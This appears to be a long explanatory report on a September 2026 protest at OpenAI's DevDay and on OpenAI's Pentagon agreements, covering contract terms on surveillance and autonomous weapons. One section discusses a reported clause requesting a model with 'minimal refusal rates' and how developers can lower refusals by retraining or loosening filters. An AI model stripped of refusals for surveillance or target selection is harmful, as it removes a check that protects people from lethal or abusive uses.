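# The CloseAI Rally at OpenAI's DevDay and Its Demands on Military Contracts, ICE and Elections

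## The rally outside OpenAI's developer conference

On 29 September 2026 a coalition of immigrant-rights, labor, faith, climate and tech-worker groups rallied outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco. Bay Resistance, a Bay Area organizing network, led the coalition. The coalition wanted OpenAI to stop contracting with the US military and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and to sign a pledge in defense of free elections. It also asked the public to quit ChatGPT. The rally was called "CloseAI: No Killer Robots for ICE, War and Fascism". "Killer robots" is the campaigners' term for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

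OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, sells its AI models to consumers, businesses and government agencies. Sam Altman is its chief executive and Greg Brockman its president. DevDay is OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and the company billed the 2026 edition as its biggest event of the year. According to *OpenAI DevDay*, an event guide on the site Robot.com, engineers, technical founders and researchers must apply for a place. They spend one day in technical sessions and workshops and meet the teams that build the products. Everyone else can watch the opening keynote online. The previous DevDay, on 6 October 2025, was also at Fort Mason, and registration cost $650.

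The protest concerns two government bodies, ICE and the Pentagon. ICE is the agency within the Department of Homeland Security that arrests, detains and deports people. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to develop trial AI systems. Late on Friday, 27 February 2026, it announced another, to run its models on the Pentagon's secret computer networks. KALW's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had just dropped OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which refused to let the department use its technology for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's deal prompted a rally against the company in San Francisco the following Tuesday, 3 March, and Local News Matters (2026)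 reported that the protesters feared those same two uses. The September rally repeated their complaint and added immigration enforcement and elections.

### The morning at Fort Mason

The organizers asked people to meet at 7:30 a.m. at Marina Green, a waterfront park just west of Fort Mason. Fort Mason is a former army post whose piers and sheds are now an arts and events center. The group then went to the conference entrance, where the organizers planned to finish at about 10 a.m.

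That timetable put the demonstrators at the gate while the audience was arriving. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison posted the first entry in his *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog* (2026) from inside the hall at 9:27, half an hour before the keynote. Developers who reached Fort Mason between eight and ten would have encountered the rally, which was due to end as the keynote stream began.

The demonstrators marched, chanted and carried signs and banners outside Fort Mason Center, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian repost of a video report by the news agency LaPresse. One banner had a message placing people above AI. Some protesters wore cardboard robot costumes and swung prop scythes to represent the killer robots in the rally's title. Zazoom noted no incidents or clashes.

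The organizers counted about 100 people, which is compatible with LaPresse's figure of "dozens". *2026 OpenAI 开发者日遭多个组织抗议* (杨, 2026) instead describes a large-scale protest. It is a short item on the Chinese technology site DoNews that relays a report by The Verge. It reports that more than 15 groups were behind the rally, including Bay Resistance, the Tech Workers Coalition and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), one of the largest unions in the United States. If the organizers' count is right, there were six or seven people per group. The list of groups is therefore better evidence of who was willing to endorse the demands publicly than of how many people each group could bring to a rally on a Tuesday morning.

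The turnout was middling for an AI protest in the city that year. Twelve days earlier, about two dozen people had gathered outside Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In July, hundreds had marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). Unlike those protests, the CloseAI rally included a major union and immigrant-rights groups. Its demands concerned OpenAI's customers, whereas the Dreamforce protesters had objected to the race to build AI itself.

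### What the coalition asked for

The wording of the demands comes from the coalition's own notice before the event and its press release afterward. It posted the release on Indybay, a Bay Area news site where anyone can publish. The release is good evidence of what the coalition wanted but weaker evidence of what happened that morning.

It addressed three demands to OpenAI:

- stop contracting with the US military;
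- stop contracting with ICE;
- sign the Businesses for Democracy Pledge, which commits a company to oppose obstacles to voting and attempts to overturn elections.

It would be easier to tell whether OpenAI had met the demand on military contracts than the one on ICE. The military agreements are public, at least in outline, and OpenAI could end them or let them lapse. But an agency can use a company's model without signing a contract with that company, either by buying another supplier's product that includes the model or by drawing on a government-wide purchase. The known case at ICE is a hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model. Under a narrow reading of "stop contracting", such a tool could stay in place. To cover it, OpenAI would also have to restrict what its resellers and partners may do.

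The pledge would cost OpenAI no revenue, but it would require the company to take a public position on elections while the coalition was also complaining about political donations by OpenAI's president.

The call to quit ChatGPT was aimed at the public, and anyone could act on it that day without waiting for OpenAI to answer. It linked the rally to QuitGPT, the boycott campaign active since the protests over the Pentagon deal in March.

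OpenAI could meet all three demands without stopping or slowing its AI development, accepting new regulation, or ending all sales to the federal government. For example, it could keep supplying ChatGPT to civilian agencies through its government-wide purchasing deal.

### Five accounts of one protest

A reader who had only one of the published accounts would have come away with a different idea of what the protest was about.

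| Account | Basis | What it stressed |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition's press release | The organizers' own | Military and ICE contracts, the election pledge, quitting ChatGPT |
| Another participant's report | A person at the rally | Palestine |
| 杨 | A relay of The Verge | Data centers' effect on the environment; power concentrated in the AI industry |
| Zazoom | A repost of LaPresse's video report | Cutting ties with the Trump administration; more regulation of AI companies |
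| Aguilar | A radio program's listing | Military and ICE contracts |

*CloseAI* (Aguilar, 2026), an episode page for the public-radio program Your Call, describes protesters who "gathered" at DevDay "today" to demand that Altman and OpenAI stop contracting with the military and ICE. But the page's listed publication time is 1:40 a.m. in San Francisco, almost six hours before anyone was due at Marina Green. Its wording closely matches the coalition's, and it confirms only what the organizers had announced.

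The only press reports made independently of the organizers are therefore those from The Verge and LaPresse, and neither led with the contracts as the coalition did. LaPresse came closest. Its phrase "cut ties with the Trump administration" is a fair summary of the demands about the military and ICE, although it is broader than what the coalition wrote. LaPresse also reported a call for regulation, which is harder to explain. It covered the rally alongside OpenAI's announcement on the Monday that it was holding back a new model because of concerns raised by its own researchers, and alongside calls from within the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. This was the week's main AI news for an international audience, and it may have influenced how the agency understood the protesters' demands. It is just as possible that some people at Fort Mason did want regulation and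 said so on camera.

The same goes for data centers and Palestine. A coalition that includes climate groups, unions and immigrant-rights groups will produce signs and speeches on all their concerns, and reporters with limited space will pick among them, so the differences between their accounts are not contradictions. Because press reports show what stood out to an observer, the written demands remain the best guide to what the coalition as a whole had agreed to ask for.

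None of these accounts quotes a reply from OpenAI to the rally. The company has answered criticism of its Pentagon contracts on other occasions.

### Jobs, electricity and housing

Speakers at the rally also made three economic complaints that its demands did not address. They said that the United States was losing 16,000 jobs a month to AI, a figure they attributed to Goldman Sachs; that data centers were pushing up electricity prices for nearby residents; and that a stock-market listing by OpenAI would make Bay Area housing even less affordable.

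Any figure for jobs lost to AI has to be an estimate. The government's payroll survey counts jobs by industry and does not record whether AI was the reason one disappeared, so economists have to infer the effect, typically by comparing occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can do little. The result depends on how they sort the occupations, what they assume would have happened without AI, and whether they subtract any jobs AI adds from those it removes.

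If the speakers' figure of 16,000 jobs lost a month is accurate, it comes to 192,000 a year, or a little over a tenth of one percent of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million and a half people in an ordinary month, about a hundred times the speakers' figure. The figure would support a claim that AI has begun to reduce employment, and the losses would matter a good deal in the occupations where they fall, but it would not support a claim of mass unemployment. It also covers AI as a whole, and OpenAI's share is unknown.

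**Electricity.** OpenAI does not dispute that it wants many more data centers. At a G20 event in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September, with protesters outside, Altman said that "we are going to need to build much more infrastructure" even with great gains in efficiency (Fortune, 2026). He argued that AI would otherwise become expensive to use.

Whether this raises household bills depends on the grid. Where power plants are scarce, a large new customer raises the price of the capacity everyone needs. The clearest American case is PJM, which operates the grid in a region running from New Jersey to Illinois, including northern Virginia's dense cluster of data centers. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and the price it paid rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to about $270 for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed more than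 $9 billion of the second year's cost to data centers, both running and forecast. Utilities pass such costs on to households.

Elsewhere, a new data center can lower other customers' bills. Much of an electricity bill pays for wires and other fixed costs, so if a grid has spare capacity, a big new customer that pays its full share reduces what everyone else has to contribute. The complaint is therefore well founded for PJM but doesn't automatically apply to California, which has its own grid and its own reasons for high prices. "Near" is also a little misleading, because households pay the rates of their utility and region. A family two hundred miles from a data center may share its costs with a family next door to it.

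The housing complaint was a forecast about what would happen if OpenAI listed on the stock market. At the time of the rally, the company was still seeking money from private investors. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* described plans to raise $30 billion in a round that could value OpenAI at around $1.4 trillion. That money would go to the company. A listing would matter for housing because it would let employees who hold shares sell them freely, usually after a waiting period of some months, and many of them live in a region that builds few homes.

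The speakers' fear that OpenAI employees' wealth would push up Bay Area housing prices is plausible, though the size of the effect is unknown. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, every one percent of OpenAI that employees own is worth $14 billion before tax, enough to buy 10,000 homes at $1.4 million each. Employees would not spend all of it on housing, and many already own a home. The money would also not arrive all at once, because OpenAI has let staff sell shares privately before any listing; in October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion worth. Some of the effect may therefore already be in Bay Area prices. The rest would be hard to isolate, since Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, had filed for its own stock-market listing by the week of DevDay.

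## The $200 million Pentagon prototype agreement

The older of the two Pentagon agreements that the coalition wanted OpenAI to give up dates from 16 June 2025. The Department of Defense listed it in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, its announcement of that day's large military awards. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brings AI into the armed forces, made the agreement with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, the company's arm for government work. OpenAI was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, and "enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for its office work, such as payroll and purchasing.

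OpenAI (2025) announced the deal the same day in *Introducing OpenAI for Government*, which described it almost entirely as office work. The announcement did not mention warfighting, and its examples were better access to health care for service members and their families, easier handling of purchasing data, and cyber defense.

The Pentagon valued the agreement at $200 million and estimated that it would be completed in July 2026, but committed only $1,999,998, about one percent, at signing. OpenAI more accurately called the $200 million a "ceiling", because the Pentagon may spend up to that amount but owes only what it has formally committed.

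Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted the agreement's schedule of about a year with the Pentagon's other big technology contracts, which can spread the announced sum over as much as a decade. The procurement database HigherGov last updated its page for the agreement, *HQ08832590012*, on 31 March 2026. By then the recorded value had grown by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the end date had moved to 15 June 2027. The agreement was therefore still running on the day of the rally, unless the Pentagon had ended it early without announcing it. In July 2026, OpenAI still referred to its "existing work with the Department of War" in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Payments for classified work may not appear in a public database, so the roughly $2 million recorded is best treated as a minimum.

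These sums are small for OpenAI. Even the full $200 million would be less than one percent of the $30 billion it was trying to raise at the time of the rally. Giving up the agreement would mainly harm its relations with the government and its chances of winning larger orders.

This was not OpenAI's largest recorded payment from the military. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract to train staff at the military's cyberwarfare branch, which almost nobody had reported. Anyone checking whether OpenAI had stopped contracting with the military would have to look beyond the two agreements that made the news.

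### How a prototype agreement works

The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI is an "other transaction agreement", which is not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. That regulation sets out how an agency making an ordinary purchase must advertise what it needs, compare bids, check a supplier's costs and divide the rights to the results. Under an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate most of these terms themselves.

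Congress allowed prototype agreements so that the military could work with companies that would otherwise avoid it. *USA*, a report on the award by the French trade site ActuIA, describes the method as a way to fund technology projects without the paperwork of a traditional contract. Generally, either a "nontraditional" defense contractor must play a significant part or industry must pay a third of the cost. A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company of any size that has not recently held a contract under the government's full cost accounting standards. HigherGov classes OpenAI as a large business and records significant nontraditional participation in the agreement.

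A successful prototype can lead to a much larger production contract. Federal law lets the Pentagon award that contract to the same company without inviting rival bids if it chose the company for the prototype by competition and the company completed the prototype successfully. The Pentagon judges whether the prototype succeeded. HigherGov lists the OpenAI agreement as competed, so the competition condition appears to be met.

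The notice that announced OpenAI's award also includes such a follow-on. The Navy's Military Sealift Command gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The command invited no other bids, citing the exception for production that follows a prototype project.

Rivals can sometimes stop a follow-on. In 2018 the Pentagon announced one worth up to $950 million for a small cloud-computing company, REAN Cloud, then cut it to $65 million after complaints. Oracle challenged it anyway, and the Government Accountability Office, which rules on such disputes, upheld the challenge. It found that the original agreement had not provided for a follow-on and that REAN Cloud had not finished the prototype.

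The Pentagon took a shorter path with OpenAI and amended the existing agreement. Amendments also need no new competition if they stay within the agreement's scope, which is wide for a project to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities". The classified-network agreement of February 2026 grew out of the prototype work through such an amendment.

The best argument for buying AI through other transaction agreements is speed, since leading models go out of date within months and an ordinary competition can take longer. But these agreements get less scrutiny. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the Pentagon had made them a priority, and that one expert considered them ideal for sweetheart deals. Poulson notes that they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, and that the Trump administration had begun phasing out anonymous access to the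 main database that did list them. *Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, says that Congress and the public often cannot see whether the military's use of AI follows the laws of war. Most of what the public knows about the terms of OpenAI's agreement comes from a lawsuit.

### What the lawsuit brought out

The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the case. On 8 September 2026, three weeks before the rally, the site reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept is not neutral toward OpenAI, because it has been suing the company since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. It disclosed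 the lawsuit in its reporting.

According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Google, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Anthropic, like OpenAI, each made a deal with the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million. In the contracts, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and military intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting", but OpenAI's announcement had covered only the mildest of them.

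The agreements also provide for a steady exchange of information that is closer to consulting than to a sale of software. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief it on what their models could do and what was coming next, and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop exercises, which simulate crises in a meeting room.

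The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said AI companies' forecasts so far had rested on little evidence and focused on speculative dangers that suited the companies. She thought independent assessors should make the forecasts instead. Her objection is strong if the Pentagon has no other source, but weaker if the military also tests the models itself, because developers know things about an unreleased model that outsiders can't.

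Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, drew a harsher conclusion. She told The Intercept that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had proclaimed red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The contracts list autonomous systems, alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, among the areas in which the Pentagon hoped to refine the companies' models. But the term also covers systems that aren't weapons, such as a supply truck that drives itself or a program that patches computers unattended. The phrase shows that the Pentagon wanted help with autonomy, but it does not establish that any of the four companies agreed to build a weapon that selects its own targets.

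If OpenAI ended its contract, as the coalition demands, the Pentagon would still have its parallel deals with Google and xAI. Both companies, unlike Anthropic, later signed agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI would no longer take part, but most of the work would probably continue.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In a revised version of OpenAI's agreement, labeled "P00003", the Pentagon asked for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". That phrase drew most of the attention given to the papers. Biddle (2026) reported the clause in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI and the Pentagon denied that it was in the final contract.

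A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Developers train models to decline certain requests and often add separate filters that block requests or answers. To lower the rate, a developer can retrain the model on different examples, change its standing instructions or loosen the filters.

Suppose an Army instructor asks for a one-page summary of how artillery crews in the First World War aimed at targets they could not see. The information is in any library, but a cautious model might still refuse because the request mentions artillery and targets. A model with a lower refusal rate would write the page. If the cautious model refuses 50 of every 1,000 requests from the instructor's school, its refusal rate is 5 percent. Retraining it to refuse only 10 would lower the rate to 1 percent and make it more useful to the school.

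A refusal rate counts every refusal alike, so declining to draw up a list of people to kill raises it as much as declining the history lesson. A developer asked only to minimize the rate has no reason to keep the first kind of refusal. Khlaaf read the clause this way, telling The Intercept that it probably meant a model with few or no safeguards, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026).

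She may be right, but the phrase could also come from a customer tired of a chatbot that refuses requests over ordinary military vocabulary. The text around the clause is heavily redacted, so a reader cannot tell whether the Pentagon meant all requests or only legitimate ones. Contracts and logs are safeguards too, since a contract can forbid a use that the model would carry out and logs can reveal it afterward. A refusal, however, stops the use before it happens, without depending on anyone in the chain of command to object.

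The timing suggests why the Pentagon cared about refusals. OpenAI and the government both signed a document, dated Friday, 6 February 2026, that records OpenAI's agreement to version P00003. The following Monday, OpenAI announced that the military would get ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had asked to use the technology for "all lawful uses", with no added restrictions from OpenAI. That permission would be of little use if the model kept refusing, so it would have made sense to ask for few refusals as well. The released pages do not make clear whether P00003 was the paperwork for GenAI.mil.

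### Did OpenAI agree to it?

The Intercept had good reason to think it held the final text. It had requested only final, executed contracts and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. When it asked for confirmation, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit replied that the document with the clause was the signed and executed version.

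The Intercept then contacted OpenAI. Within hours of the first answer, the government's lawyer told the site to disregard it because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, suggested in an interview that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. He said OpenAI "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

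Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's. It would still be true if the clause had been in force in February and a later amendment had replaced it, but Evans's would not.

The paper of 6 February does not settle the question, even though both sides signed it. In federal contract numbering, "P00003" marks the third modification of an agreement, and a draft would have the same number as the final version. The signatures show that the two sides agreed on *a* P00003, but not that it was the text The Intercept received.

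The draft explanation is more likely. It would mean that the Pentagon released the wrong files, two of them by The Intercept's count, and that its lawyer assumed papers released as final were final. Both are ordinary mistakes. The alternative would mean that OpenAI made a flat public denial about a document that could still come out in the same lawsuit. OpenAI had also written, in its account of the classified-network deal, that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". That fits Evans's account, though it comes from the same interested party.

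The signed text of P00003 would settle the question, but neither side appears to have published it by early December 2026, and no later report of a resolution has surfaced.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The coalition could fairly cite the papers as evidence of what the military wanted, but not as evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply it. The signed text would not show how the military's version behaves either, because, as Direct Message News points out, OpenAI could build a model that seldom refuses without any clause requiring it. A direct test would be to run the same requests through the military and public versions and publish both refusal rates.

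### OpenAI's own rules on military work

When OpenAI announced the prototype agreement in 2025, it promised that all uses would follow its usage policies, the rules its customers accept. That promise restricts the Pentagon only as much as the policies do, and OpenAI has rewritten them several times.

OpenAI banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when it removed that phrase and kept narrower bans on developing weapons and harming people. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes a spokesperson who explained that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had been unclear whether the old rule allowed this.

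The DARPA work was a real difficulty, but a narrow exception for cyber defense would have solved it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, suspected at the time that the new wording "evades the question of military contracting and warfighting operations" (Reader Supported News, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, reposted from The Intercept). Another OpenAI spokesperson declined to clarify whether the ban on harming others covered all military use apart from weapons development. Seventeen months later, OpenAI had an agreement whose stated purpose included "warfighting".

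OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), dated 29 October 2025, were in force on the day of the rally and prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use". A copy printed earlier that month also barred "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The old rule had excluded the military as a customer, but by the autumn of 2025 it could be one if OpenAI approved.

In July 2026 OpenAI published the principles it uses to decide what to approve. Under them, it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations, and it states that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed" but call for heightened scrutiny.

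In its principles on the use of force, OpenAI rejects systems that pick and attack targets without "appropriate" human authorization, but it adds that this "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". It requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the length of time and the constraints under which the system operates. Some weapons that the campaigners would call killer robots could therefore satisfy OpenAI's principles. The classified-network agreement has separate wording on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI describes as consistent with the principles.

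OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. The document keeps the ban on weapons development and use and extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. It also lets OpenAI grant particular partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", but OpenAI does not list the restrictions it may waive. OpenAI is willing to consider targeting work, so it cannot be applying its weapons ban literally to every military customer. The limits that matter for the Pentagon are therefore those in the principles and the contract, and the public can read only the principles in full.

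OpenAI posted this revision on 21 October, three weeks after the rally. The protest probably did not prompt it, since most of the changes on military work came from principles OpenAI had published in July.

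## The classified-network agreement and its limits on surveillance and weapons

The coalition's press release claimed that OpenAI's $200 million contract "opens the door" to domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The public argument over those dangers arose mainly from a later deal, the classified-network agreement that OpenAI announced at the end of February 2026. It is defensible to apply the claim to the earlier contract, because the later deal amended it. But the contract wording that OpenAI has published on surveillance and weapons dates from February and March 2026, so the claim should be tested against that wording.

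The agreement's original wording left a wide gap in its limits on surveillance, but OpenAI and the Pentagon closed most of it within a few days. Its limits on weapons add little to existing Pentagon policy. The stronger barrier is technical, since OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and does not install them on weapons. No public evidence shows that the military has used OpenAI's models for surveillance or weapons.

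### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's deal

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a 27 August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes the conflict that followed, mostly from facts neither side disputed. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave commercial customers, such as permission for offensive cyber operations, but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

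In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, under which the supplier agrees in advance to any use the law allows.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably. The Pentagon objected to giving a company any say over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time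 for an exception to a red line. If so, a commander might have had to wait for Anthropic's permission during combat. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:00 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead treating Anthropic as essential and forcing it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing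 any business with the company.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day. The company wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February, that it had wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI labs. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic. Altman spent part of the weekend defending the deal on X and admitted that the "optics don't look good", according to Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).

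Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by Monday, 2 March, Altman was telling employees that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He asked Michael to rework the deal, and the two sides agreed on extra wording about surveillance but had not yet formally signed it. OpenAI added the new wording to its post the same day. The post lists no later change to the terms.

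### The terms on surveillance

The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". For intelligence work, the February version required any handling of private information to comply with the main intelligence laws, Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose, and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It also barred using the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". U.S. persons are, roughly, American citizens, permanent residents and American organizations.

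The words "unconstrained" and "private" made this ban weak. Nearly every official program has some constraint, even if it is only a supervisor's signature, so few would count as unconstrained. Axios pointed out that a clause about "private information" did not cover the location, web-browsing and financial records that data brokers sell.

The March amendment added two sentences. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

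OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, would not use OpenAI's services. According to OpenAI's post, serving them would take "a new agreement", but Altman wrote on X that it would take "a follow-on modification". A modification would be much easier to make, since the classified-network agreement was itself a modification of an existing contract. The Pentagon's promise is also missing from the contract language that OpenAI published. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's confused messages that week had deepened doubts about whether it would refuse the government anything.

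A separate sentence, unchanged since February, bars the use of OpenAI's models for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act, from 1878, generally keeps the military out of civilian policing, but Congress has made exceptions. The best known is the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops to put down unrest. If a president invoked it, the agreement's sentence on policing would not stop those troops from using the models, although the March ban on tracking Americans would still apply.

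### One request under both versions

Suppose the Pentagon buys a file of phone locations from a data broker. The file has no names, but it covers 20,000 people who carried phones at a demonstration in Chicago. An analyst has a tip that a foreign agent was in the crowd. She asks the model to find every phone that was there, trace each one to where it is kept overnight, and list the addresses. An address is usually enough to identify a phone's owner, so the result is nearly a list of who attended.

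Under the February wording, a Pentagon lawyer could have approved the request because the tip supplies a foreign intelligence purpose and a query with a written justification is not "unconstrained". The lawyer could also have argued that data sold openly is not "private information".

The government has reasoned this way before. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone-location data, some of it from phones in the United States, and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased data. A judge might reject that view, but only if someone learned of the search and sued.

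The March wording forbids the analyst's request because she would be deliberately tracking people who are mostly Americans. It no longer matters that the data was for sale.

A narrower request is harder to judge. The analyst might ask only for phones at the demonstration that had also been inside a certain foreign embassy that month. The model would still have to search the movements of all 20,000 people, and its answer might include Americans who had gone to the embassy for a visa. But the Pentagon could argue that it was deliberately looking for one foreign agent and came across the Americans by accident.

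The best legal objection to the March wording is that "intentionally" and "deliberate" make the ban depend on the user's purpose. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, shows how much surveillance such wording can allow. It forbade agencies to intentionally target Americans, but they still collected Americans' messages to and from foreign targets, and analysts could later search the collected messages for a particular American.

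Another objection is that the new ban opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", so it might forbid only what the law already forbids. The ban's second sentence makes that reading hard to defend, because it rules out a practice that the government considers legal.

The Pentagon replied that it had never wanted to spy on Americans. An official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI said that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and that the contract now makes this explicit. These replies may be sincere about the Pentagon's present intentions, but they don't establish who decides whether a search like the one involving the embassy was deliberate. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide first, probably in secret.

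The coalition's claim about surveillance was therefore well founded for the February wording. By the time of the rally, it was true only in a weaker sense, because the agreement allowed searches aimed at someone else that also collect Americans' information, and a later modification could extend the agreement to the NSA.

### The terms on autonomous weapons

OpenAI and the Pentagon left the weapons terms as they were in February. Futurism's *Against the Machine* noted that Altman's apology for the rushed deal did not mention autonomous weapons.

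OpenAI's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract is narrower, barring the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars letting the system make other high-stakes decisions that the same laws and policies require a person to approve. The published terms include nothing else on human responsibility for the use of force.

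How much this forbids depends on what Pentagon policy requires. The contract cites that policy, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, for its testing rules. The directive calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon may build and field an autonomous weapon if senior officials review it first, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

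A commander might, for example, launch a drone to find and destroy enemy radars in a fixed area over the next two hours, without anyone approving each attack. The Pentagon could say that the launch involved an appropriate level of human judgment because the commander chose the kind of target, the place and the time. If policy does not require human control over each attack, the contract's ban does not apply.

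The word "independently" narrows the ban further. If a model proposes eighty targets in an hour and an officer approves each one, the model has not directed the weapons independently, even though the officer had only 45 seconds per target. Military ethicists have long disputed whether such approval counts as human control, and the contract leaves that decision to the Pentagon.

OpenAI's main reply, which does not rest on this wording, is that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, whereas the agreement covers only models running in the cloud. This is a good argument in the case of drones, because a large model on a distant server responds slowly and an enemy can jam the link. A New York Times report of 24 August, as summarized by The Intercept, described fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software that runs on Nvidia chips.

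The argument is weaker for decisions made earlier. A model in the cloud could choose the targets for a missile salvo before launch, and the missiles would not need a model on board. OpenAI would then have to rely on the contract's wording, filters that block the request, or its own review of targeting work, which its July principles allow case by case.

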